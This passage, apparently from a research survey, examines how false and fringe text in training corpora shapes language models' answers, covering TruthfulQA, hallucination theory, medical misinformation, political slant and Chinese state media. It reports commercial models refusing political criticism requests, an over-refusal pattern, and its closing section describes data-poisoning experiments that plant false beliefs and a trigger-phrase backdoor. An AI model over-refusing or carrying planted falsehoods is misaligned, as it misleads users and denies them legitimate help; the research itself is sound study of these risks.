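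The finding about size no longer describes current models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) had already shown that on six of eleven other tasks where performance fell with size, it rose again in sufficiently large models. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest on TruthfulQA and that even base models seem to improve with size. They are less sure that this holds for the original version, in which models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement. Newer models may also have trained on the questions and answers, which have been online since 2021.

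The multiple-choice scores have problems too. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without access to the questions. Evans and his co-authors replaced that version with one that pairs one true answer with one false one, but *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these true answers can also be identified by their style. Its classifier used six features of the answer text, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones.

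This is partly because the questions ask about misconceptions, so the right reply is often "No". But a model could therefore gain points by disagreeing more often. Namjoo and his co-authors offer a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier does little better than chance. The ranking of 14 open models barely changes on the cleaned set, so past comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

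### False statements from an error-free corpus

A model can learn imitative falsehoods only from false text, but in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a calibrated base model would make false statements even if every sentence in its corpus were true.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. Some of these facts appear only once in the corpus. By an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, their share of all the facts in the sample approximates the chance that the next true statement will be one that the corpus doesn't contain. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to unseen statements. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. A person has one birthday and 364 or so wrong ones, so nearly all of this probability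 goes to falsehoods. In short,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small error terms.

If half of the lunch reports in a corpus appear only once, about half of the lunch reports a calibrated model generates will be false.

The bound depends on assumptions about how probability spreads over the unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under the weaker set of assumptions, one error term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound no longer rules anything out. The bound also applies only to calibrated models. Post-training can teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the model then no longer matches the corpus.

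The theorem's main implication for fringe text is that filtering out every conspiracy site would not stop a base model from inventing facts such as birthdays. The theorem also doesn't explain why models repeat well-known conspiracy theories, which appear in a corpus thousands of times. Kalai and colleagues attribute this repetition to "garbage in, garbage out", a separate source of error that they don't treat formally, and note that post-training reduces it.

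### The persona hypothesis

Researchers can often tell from a model's internal state whether a statement is true, although nobody labelled the training text as true or false. A model that only matched frequencies would favour the most common statement instead. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Web text comes from many authors, and the reliable ones resemble one another, perhaps in their formal style or in the facts they accept. A model can learn this cluster as a "truthful persona". Given new text, it infers what kind of author probably wrote it and continues as that kind of author would.

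This implies that evidence about an author's reliability on vaccines should change the model's predictions about the same author's claims on climate, which goes further than recognising a particular forum.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early open chat model. A simple classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from the model's internal state after the question but before any answer, with an F1 score of about 65%. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 32% of its answers truthful before this training and 58% after. Training on false answers cut the figure to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the gain did not come from general practice at answering questions.

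Stylistic cues in TruthfulQA can give away the right answer, which weakens this result. Joshi and colleagues note that the right answer is often "no", so Alpaca may have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. That drop is better evidence of a general shift, although it would also occur if the model had learned to agree with whatever a question implies.

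A second experiment avoids these problems by using invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation was labelled with the "agent" that wrote it. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two corpora of these equations. In the first, some agents were reliable on every operator and others on none. In the second, each agent was reliable on a different subset of operators. The researchers then tested the models on equations that paired an agent with an operator it had not used in the training data. With the first corpus, the model gave true answers for the reliable agent and false ones for the unreliable agent. With the second, it gave false answers even for the most reliable agent, because the most similar agent in training had been wrong about that operator.

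The models also represented both answers internally. For the held-out operator, classifiers recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent had written the equation. Learning the false answer had not erased the true one, and the inferred author seemed to determine which answer the model gave. This may be why a modest amount of post-training can make a model much more truthful.

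Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model can learn to tell true statements from false ones without clues from style, as long as false statements cluster together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. They trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. Knowing which kind of pair it is reduces the loss by up to 1 bit per prediction when half of the pairs are correct, and by about 0.08 bits when 99% are correct.

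Even when 99% of the pairs were correct, the models learned to separate true from false contexts. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation emerged after about 7,500. It also emerged when 99.9% of the pairs were correct. When every pair was correct, it emerged only in a simplified version of the model with fixed attention. So a small amount of false text may teach a model to tell true contexts from false ones.

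The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles with every event labelled, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as "false".

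Their test of Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. The model assigned 4.55 times less probability to the correct ending of a new sentence when the two sentences before it were false than when they were true.

Neither study establishes that models track whether a claim is true rather than whether it sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) separates the two by showing a model claims that are obviously true or false, then testing it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what merely sounds true, with no steady improvement. Misconceptions survive because they sound true, so what is true and what sounds true will often differ on fringe claims.

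### The compression hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, and left open whether truth is simpler in real text. According to the compression hypothesis, it often is. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model M that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M),

the length of the rules plus the length of the data D once the rules are known. One rule of algebra produces every correct answer to a type of problem, while a thousand unrelated mistakes need a thousand separate entries. Training should therefore favour the truth when errors are scattered. A coherent falsehood, which follows a consistent rule or story, is about as cheap to store as the truth and should face no such handicap.

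In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training transformers from scratch on mathematics. His main corpus has 5,000 problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. A coherent error applies the same false rule everywhere, for example by expanding a(b + c) as ab + c, which gives 2x + 5.

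The usual way to score such a model is to compare its probability for the correct answer with its probability for one wrong answer. This is misleading when errors take many forms. If half of the solutions are correct and the other half are split evenly among N different errors, a model that merely copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With five errors, each error gets 0.1, so the correct answer scores higher in every comparison even though the model has no bias toward correct answers.

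Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the errors that his generator can produce:

share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + sum of p over all the errors).

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.5, so a model that copies frequencies always scores 50%. A higher score shows a real preference for the correct answer.

For models with 86 million parameters and random errors, the correct answer's share was 59.0%. It was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second mathematical corpus. Two older measures, the correct answer's share against a single error (77.6%) and its win rate in pairwise comparisons (87.4%), overstate the advantage three- to fourfold. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main corpus, but on the second the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards. The share is biased downwards in very small models, which spread probability over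 wrong answers even when their training data contains none, so it could miss a weak preference.

The correct answer had no advantage over coherent false rules at any model size. Models favoured it in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons on the main corpus, and Krestnikov attributes the gap below 50% to differences in answer length. The outcome depended on how frequent each rule was. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because there is only one false answer.

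These results fit the compression hypothesis, but they don't show that compression is the cause. The first version of the paper claimed that the preference for truth grows as the false system becomes more complex, but Krestnikov withdraws that claim in the latest version, from November 2026. One of the supporting experiments assigned several false rules to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the correct answer's pairwise win rate rose from 79% to 90%, but its share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The preference appeared to grow because the errors were divided among more forms. In the other experiment, a longer false rule also raised the pairwise win rate but left the share roughly flat. Krestnikov now calls compression a motivation for the work rather than a mechanism he has measured.

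A newer experiment suggests that the deciding factor is whether the model can predict the error. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus an offset, and the conditions differed in how the offset was chosen. The table gives the range of results for models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
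|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From a table, using one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

When a visible digit determined the error, the correct answer's share fell below 50%, but it was still more likely than the wrong answer that the digit selected, with about 65% of the probability between the two. Krestnikov kept only the ratios, so he can't tell whether the models moved towards the false system or became less sure of the right answer. The rule about consistent errors also has an exception. In the experiment on rule length, the correct answer held 55.6% against the simplest single false rule at 86 million parameters, and he doesn't know why.

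### From false algebra to conspiracy theories

Popular conspiracy theories are much more like the coherent errors than the random ones. Thousands of pages claiming the moon landing was faked describe the same motive, film studio and waving flag. If Krestnikov's result carries over, the probability a model assigns to such a story depends on how often it appears and in what context, not on whether it is true. A thousand pages repeating one invented story would then do more harm than a thousand pages with unrelated mistakes. The risk would be greatest in data voids, where the false story may also be the most common one.

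There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over fully. A false rule in a mathematics corpus contradicts only the correct solutions to the same problems, whereas the claim that the moon landing was faked contradicts much other text, including work on lunar rocks and the history of the Soviet space programme. Conspiracy theories are also less consistent than algebra, because rival versions contradict one another.

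The outcome may depend heavily on this agreement with other text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles and trained Llama 2 7B further on the result. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones in 64% of tests, and over those from social-media-style ones in 61%. It favoured carefully spelled biographies over poorly spelled ones in 60%. When the researchers added plainly written biographies that agreed with the novel-style versions by nine to one, the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style reversed, even for people who had no such extra biographies.

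On this account, poor spelling and disagreement with most other pages would each make a model less likely to adopt a forum post's claims. A polished style would make it more likely to adopt the claims of an article promoting a false cure, and the article would contradict little if few other pages discuss the cure. But this evidence also comes from invented biographies, and the model had already finished pretraining.

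Krestnikov did try natural text, replacing names and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs. When he made the same replacements throughout, models of up to 86 million parameters favoured the original paragraph only 46% to 49% of the time, so they did not filter out a consistent falsehood there either. He could draw no conclusion about random replacements, because the share measure requires a list of every false version, and a typical paragraph has eight places to change, which makes such a list impossible to compile. The same problem would arise with conspiracy sites, where a claim can be worded in any number of ways. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and go through post-training.

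## Comparing what training corpora say with what models say

If the probability a model gives a claim depends on how often that claim appears relative to competing claims, the effect should be visible in models trained on ordinary web text. Researchers have looked for this effect by measuring how a corpus treats a claim and then asking models about it. This method needs no new training run and works with real conspiracy theories and propaganda instead of invented arithmetic, but a match between corpus and model can have several causes.

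### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, applied this method to medicine. They searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama (an open reconstruction of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama models) for 12 pairs of keywords that stand for disputed or debunked claims, such as "vaccines" and "autism".

For each pair, they collected the documents that contain both words. The two words often share a page by chance, so the researchers kept up to 100 documents in which they stand within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each of these documents as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The supporting ratio leaves out the unclear ones:

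R = supporting / (supporting + opposing).

Suppose 100,000 documents contain both words, and the researchers scan 200 of them to find 100 in which the words are close together. GPT-4o labels 20 of those 100 as supporting, 45 as opposing and 35 as unclear. The supporting ratio is 20/(20 + 45), or 31%. Since half of the scanned documents had the words close together, and 20% of those were supporting, the estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus is 0.5 × 0.20 × 100,000, or 10,000.

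| Claim | Supporting ratio in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma | Supporting ratio in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% |
| Fluoride and cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% |
| Gerson diet and cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% |
| Antiperspirant and breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% |
| Vaccines and autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% |
| Ivermectin and covid | 30% | 27,000 | 35% |
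| Masks and oxygenation | 29% | 390 | 33% |
| Chelation and autism | 23% | 990 | 24% |
| Chelation and cancer | 20% | 780 | 0% |
| 5G and covid | 13% | 7,000 | 4% |
| "Miracle Mineral Solution" and autism | 6% | 120 | 5% |
| Vaccines and microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% |

The claims rank very differently by ratio and by count. Dolma has about 140 times as many documents linking vaccines to autism as documents recommending magnets for arthritis. But the vaccine claim is so notorious that documents opposing it outnumber those supporting it by more than two to one, whereas few people have written against magnets. Even for the well-established statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, 17% of the Dolma documents that took a side were against it.

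Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from research papers or medical encyclopedias. A filter aimed at fringe sites would miss some of this text, since it includes news articles.

Jia and colleagues then questioned four general-purpose models of 7 to 11 billion parameters: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct. For each claim, they asked directly whether there was any evidence for it, and also asked a question that presupposed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"

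The models denied the claim in 85% of their answers to direct questions and supported it in 10%. When the question presupposed the claim, denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. With four models and 12 claims, each form of question had 48 answers, so supportive answers rose from about 5 to about 15. For example, all four models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but Alpaca and Flan T5 gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them. Models with extra medical training did no better on the direct questions, supporting the claim in 17% of answers, and only slightly better on the questions that presupposed it, at 27%.

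The strong effect of a question's phrasing fits the idea that models continue a text in keeping with its context, since web pages about how chelation treats cancer are more likely to recommend it than pages about the evidence for it. It also fits a tendency, perhaps acquired in post-training, to go along with whatever the user assumes. If a model simply stored each claim as true or false, the phrasing would not affect its answers so much.

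To compare answers with the corpus, Jia and colleagues gave each denial 0 points, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2, then added the points for both forms of the question. This score had a correlation of 0.28 with the supporting ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. The ratio was the better predictor, as the theory implies, but Jia and colleagues call neither correlation strong. With 12 claims, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

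Jia and colleagues' other evidence is also thin. When they split the claims into halves with low and high supporting ratios, OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.67 and Alpaca's from 0.5 to 1.5. With six claims in each half, OLMo's totals differ by only two points, and one changed answer could account for both. The two claims they highlight, about fluoride and magnets, fit the pattern well, and none of the three models with open corpora denied either. But in RedPajama, the Gerson diet had a slightly higher supporting ratio than both.

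The ratios are rough too. If 65 documents support or refute a claim, as in the worked example, a measured ratio of 31% is consistent with a true ratio between about 20% and 42%. GPT-4o assigned all the document labels and one author classified the models' answers, so mistakes by either would distort the comparison. The models were small even when the study appeared, and current ones may well reject presuppositions that Alpaca accepted. The study is good evidence that open corpora contain a lot of support for false medical claims and that the wording of a question affects the answer. It offers only suggestive evidence on whether the supporting ratio explains which claims a model repeats.

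### When every corpus looks alike

Jia and colleagues found a much stronger correlation in the same paper's second experiment, on medical abbreviations. They estimated how many documents use each abbreviation in its medical sense and tested whether models could expand it. Across 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings, the correlation between this count and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and corpus. "AVSS", which stands for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears with its expansion in only 12 Dolma documents and in none from the other two corpora. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

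One reason for the difference may be that nobody disputes what an abbreviation means, so the number of documents that explain it is a fair measure of how much a model can learn about it. For a disputed claim, the number of documents that contradict it also matters.

Even this strong correlation doesn't show which documents a model learned from. Alpaca's accuracy correlated less with counts in RedPajama, the stand-in for its own pretraining corpus (0.56), than with counts in C4 and Dolma (0.64 for each). Terms that are common in one corpus are common in the others, because all of them draw on much the same web. A correlation with a corpus may therefore only mean that the model learned from similar text.

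The same difficulty affects a larger comparison of political opinions. Ceron and colleagues, whose counts of left- and right-leaning documents appeared earlier, also examined which side those documents take on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, and the researchers computed

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

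where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. This is the supporting ratio on a different scale, since it equals 2R − 1. A ratio of 31% corresponds to a stance of −0.38.

They measured the models' opinions more thoroughly than Jia and colleagues did. They took 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and wrote each in six versions, including paraphrases, a negation and a reversal of meaning. They combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for 2,160 answers per statement. A stance close to 1 or −1 means the model consistently took one side, so the method measures an opinion's stability as well as its direction.

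Across the eight issues, the correlation between stances in the corpora and in the models was 0.88. If each issue counts as one data point, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. The three base models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, had little training data in common, so a shared dataset cannot explain the result.

However, the positions in their separate corpora were very similar on the eight issues, so it is hard to tell whether each model reflects its own corpus or all three reflect opinions that are widespread on the English-language web. The distinction matters to developers because swapping one general web corpus for another might change a model's politics very little.

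The study also helps to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Most of the base models already had opinions that matched their pretraining data, so post-training does not seem to be the only source of models' politics, though its data can lean further left. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main Olmo 3 corpus, and by 6.28 to 1 and 4.46 to 1 in two of its post-training datasets. These findings concern policy preferences rather than false beliefs, and a corpus could shape a model's view of taxation without changing whether it accepts that the moon landings happened.

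### Chinese state media from corpus to chatbot

The most ambitious attempt to link a corpus to model outputs is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in May. It examined Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning text that the state scripts or curates. It combined six studies because no single one could trace text from a government office to a commercial chatbot's answers.

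The first study looked for such text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from web crawls. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the reference texts were 530,694 newspaper articles that the researchers had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app of the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers split every text into overlapping five-word sequences and measured how similar each CulturaX document was to the reference articles.

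A companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, gives the threshold as a cosine similarity of 0.2. For two texts of equal length without repeated sequences, this means they share a fifth of their five-word sequences. Of 189.5 million Chinese documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) passed, as did 24% of those that mention the party's plenums, its periodic leadership meetings. State-coordinated documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

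*Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, from UC San Diego, found that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, and that the rest had spread to other websites. The matches made up 1.64% of Chinese documents, so those from known domains made up about 0.2%. WorldStateMedia found about the same share by searching FineWeb-2 for outlets' addresses. The corpora and the lists of outlets differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but the comparison suggests that audits by web address miss most copies of state text. Matching by wording can overcount, because a critical article that quotes a long official speech could also pass the threshold.

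Commercial developers might have filtered this text out, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised it. *Memorization Evidence* describes how the team gave each model the first halves of distinctive 20-word phrases, 1,000 from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general web text, and compared its continuations with the originals. A continuation counted as memorised if its edit distance from the original, scaled from 0 to 1, was below 0.4, so it didn't have to be exact. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and 10% of the state-media phrases, which was at least as many as they completed from general web text.

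This makes it very likely that the models were trained on the phrases, although official slogans also appear in foreign news reports and academic work. Messing, a co-author, reports much higher rates for newer models, but part of that increase may come from changes in the procedure. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The revised scoring accepts a match anywhere in the output, so a longer answer has more chances to contain one.

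### Adding state media to Llama 2

Most of the causal argument rests on the third study, which is an experiment. The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on Chinese documents. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*). One copy trained on state-scripted news. Of the two control copies, one trained on other news from state-controlled outlets and the other on general Chinese web text from CulturaX.

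The researchers then asked each copy about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable than one from a Llama 2 model without the added Chinese text. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose the copy's answer half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose the copy's answer nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese.

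The change was sometimes large. Before the extra training, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the model called it "an autocratic country". After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country and referred to "people's democracy", a Communist Party term. But the 80% is the share of comparisons won, so it doesn't measure how far the answers moved. A model could win every comparison with answers that were only slightly more favorable.

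In *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, all three corpora made the answers more favourable, including the general web text used as a control. So part of the near-80% result comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, some of which is itself state-coordinated. Better evidence for an effect of propaganda is that scripted news shifted the answers most, followed by other state-controlled news and then general web text.

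Most general web text is not about politics, so its smaller effect could reflect its subject as well as its source. The other state-controlled news is a closer comparison, and its smaller effect suggests that scripting matters in addition to state control. Testing independent Chinese-language reporting on the same leaders would have shown whether political news in general changes the answers or only state-controlled news does.

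The effect also spread to questions in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with the training text. This indicates that the model had learned more than phrases to repeat in one language, though the limited spread to other scripts means that what it learned was not fully general.

Like other experiments with continued pretraining, this one probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary pretraining run. The articles were all added at the end of training, and the research team acknowledges in a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that recently added documents have more influence on a model.

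### The same question in two languages

Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude without state media, so the fourth study looked for an indirect sign of its influence. If Chinese state media shaped these models, they should answer questions about China more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The team wrote 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions, asked each in both languages and translated the answers so that a judge could compare them in one language.

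The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models' answers, and Opus judged the Claude models' answers. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which answer came from which language, also compared GPT-3.5's answers. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. The lower figure for other countries rules out the explanation that models are more polite about every country in Chinese.

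Questions written by researchers may be unusual, so the fifth study used 822 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese, along with English translations. According to the newsletter, the Chinese answer was more favourable in nearly 75% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the researchers' choice of questions.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the speakers of the national language live in that country, so the government has an unusually strong influence on text in the language. Models answered 6,051 questions in English and in the national languages, and the researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the national language was more favourable to those in power than its English answer 75% of the time for countries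 in the worst category for press freedom, and 54% of the time for countries in the best.

All the commercial models in the published paper have since been retired, so the team repeated the audits with newer ones. *Model Audit* reports a gap in the same direction for all nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing found a correlation of −0.89 across countries between press freedom and current models' tendency to favour a country's government in that country's language.

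The reruns also handle refusals better. In the original procedure, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so a model that refused more often in one language could create a gap without expressing any opinion. The newer audits leave out every question that a model refused in either language, which removes a lot of data for some models. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese audit.

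Comparing a model's answers between languages can miss a slant that appears in both, as it does with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its Chinese answers were more favourable to China than its English ones only 59% of the time, a modest gap for such a model, because its English answers were already strongly favourable and described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". When the researchers compared models within each language, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both.

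### Other explanations for the gap

Waight and colleagues describe the 37-country result as correlational, and the research team writes in Good Authority that none of the studies could prove the claim alone. They argue that each study rules out an objection to the others. The memorisation test makes it unlikely that companies filtered out all state media. The Llama experiment shows that training on state media can change a model's answers, and the questions about other countries make it unlikely that the effect comes from the Chinese language in general. They also say they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past, or that AI companies have tried to please those governments.

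The audit's results could also reflect its use of English answers as the baseline, because English-language text is itself likely to be more critical of governments that restrict the press. If Norwegian and Turkmen text were equally neutral about their respective governments, but English text praised Norway's and criticised Turkmenistan's, the audit would find a larger gap for Turkmenistan even if Turkmen state media had no effect. The memorisation and retraining studies make state media a plausible cause in China's case, but the team has no similar evidence for the other 37 countries.

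Post-training is another possible cause. Osmonbekov describes a separate investigation by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries, although the testers were in Australia. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to produce flyers criticising the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. Such refusals could occur without propaganda in the pretraining corpus, because a model could have learned correctly that criticising the king is illegal in Thailand and learned in post-training to be cautious about illegal acts. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so the behaviour depends on how developers train and configure a model.

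A third possibility, based on the persona hypothesis, is that a question in Chinese leads the model to answer like the kind of author who writes about politics on the Chinese web. The favourable answer would still come from pretraining data, but the model would not have learned to treat the government's account as true in general. If a model describes China as democratic in one language and autocratic in another, it has no stable belief on the matter in the sense used here.

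The six studies also measure favourability, not falsehood. A judge chose the answer that reflected more positively on a leader or institution, without checking either for accuracy. An answer can be favourable because it invents an achievement, leaves out a massacre or accurately reports economic growth. In some cases the English answer might be the less accurate one. The paper therefore gives strong reason to think that state-coordinated text can change a model's political slant, but it doesn't estimate how many false statements result.

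### Different answers during one pretraining run

Comparisons between corpora and models usually use one finished version of each model. The developers of Olmo 3 and Apertus, both fully open models, also released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can examine many versions from a single run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026) used these checkpoints to find the switches, described earlier, between following what is true and following what merely sounds true.

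These switches are hard to explain by the content of the corpus. The researchers used only checkpoints from the main pretraining stage, where documents appear in random order, so the mix of reliable and unreliable text stays roughly constant. A count of fringe pages would give the same result for two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently.

An arithmetic test from the same study shows the size of the swings most clearly. The prompt contains three solved problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer is not 4, so continuing the pattern gives a wrong answer. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved 81% of such problems after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The truth test's prompt also contains a pattern that suggests a wrong answer.

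Ordinary evaluation noise seems unlikely to have caused the swings, since scores on ten common datasets remained stable over the same period. The researchers also compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so formatting errors could not have caused them. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Larger models were generally steadier on easy tasks but showed the same instability on harder ones.

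The models changed which pattern they picked up from the examples in the prompt. Their stable scores on common datasets suggest that they were not repeatedly losing and relearning facts. A plain question about vaccines might therefore get steadier answers than the truth test did. Still, with 12 claims and one checkpoint per model, as in Jia and colleagues' comparison, researchers could easily mistake a temporary swing for an effect of the corpus. Where developers have released neighbouring checkpoints, testing several of them would reduce this risk with little extra work.

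The researchers suspect that general ways of solving a task compete with superficial ones for a model's limited capacity, and that the particular documents in each stretch of training help determine which kind the model learns. They found that selecting the pretraining data could make the behaviour more stable. This is evidence that data affects the outcome, and it comes from changing what a model trains on, which cannot be done by comparing an existing corpus with an existing model.

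## Experiments that add false text to training

Some researchers add false text to a training set to find out what causes a model to give false answers. They vary the number or share of false documents and compare the resulting models with one trained on ordinary or true text.

Studies report doses of false text on two scales. A dose can be a tiny share of the corpus but a large share of the text on its topic, as with the propaganda network's story about a secret laboratory. Studies that train models from scratch usually give the share of the whole corpus. Studies of continued pretraining often use a small corpus that covers little besides the test facts, so their percentages are closer to a share of the text on the topic and look much larger.

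### Small doses in training from scratch

In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training corpus, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, a total of 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

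The effect is modest whether that percentage is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 20% of a model's responses were harmful before, the figure would rise to 21% in the first case and 24.8% in the second. The study's design was sound in two important respects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation without Triggers* that it had a baseline without the false text and that its clinical reviewers judged passages blind.

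*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks. This is unsurprising because the false text covered such a narrow range of topics. If a medical exam has 1,000 questions and ten concern vaccines, a model that gets all ten wrong because of the false text loses one percentage point. Misinformation may also appear only in longer answers, which a multiple-choice exam would not test.

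In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether false beliefs survive post-training. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with false or biased dialogues inserted at random positions to make up 0.1% of the tokens. The dialogues covered 50 factual comparisons, always with the wrong answer (for example, that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest), and 50 comparisons of rival products, with the favoured product chosen at random. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each comparison and kept ten of each 50 out of training for the test.

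After post-training, these models favoured the planted answer more often than models trained without the added dialogues, for both facts and products. The paper shows the sizes of the increases only in charts whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the dialogues changed a minority of the comparisons. The widely repeated figure of 0.001% also comes from this paper, but it is the dose that made models produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, so it is not evidence about false beliefs.

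Even 0.1% is a lot of text for 100 comparisons. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens, as much as all the vaccine misinformation in Alber and colleagues' experiment.

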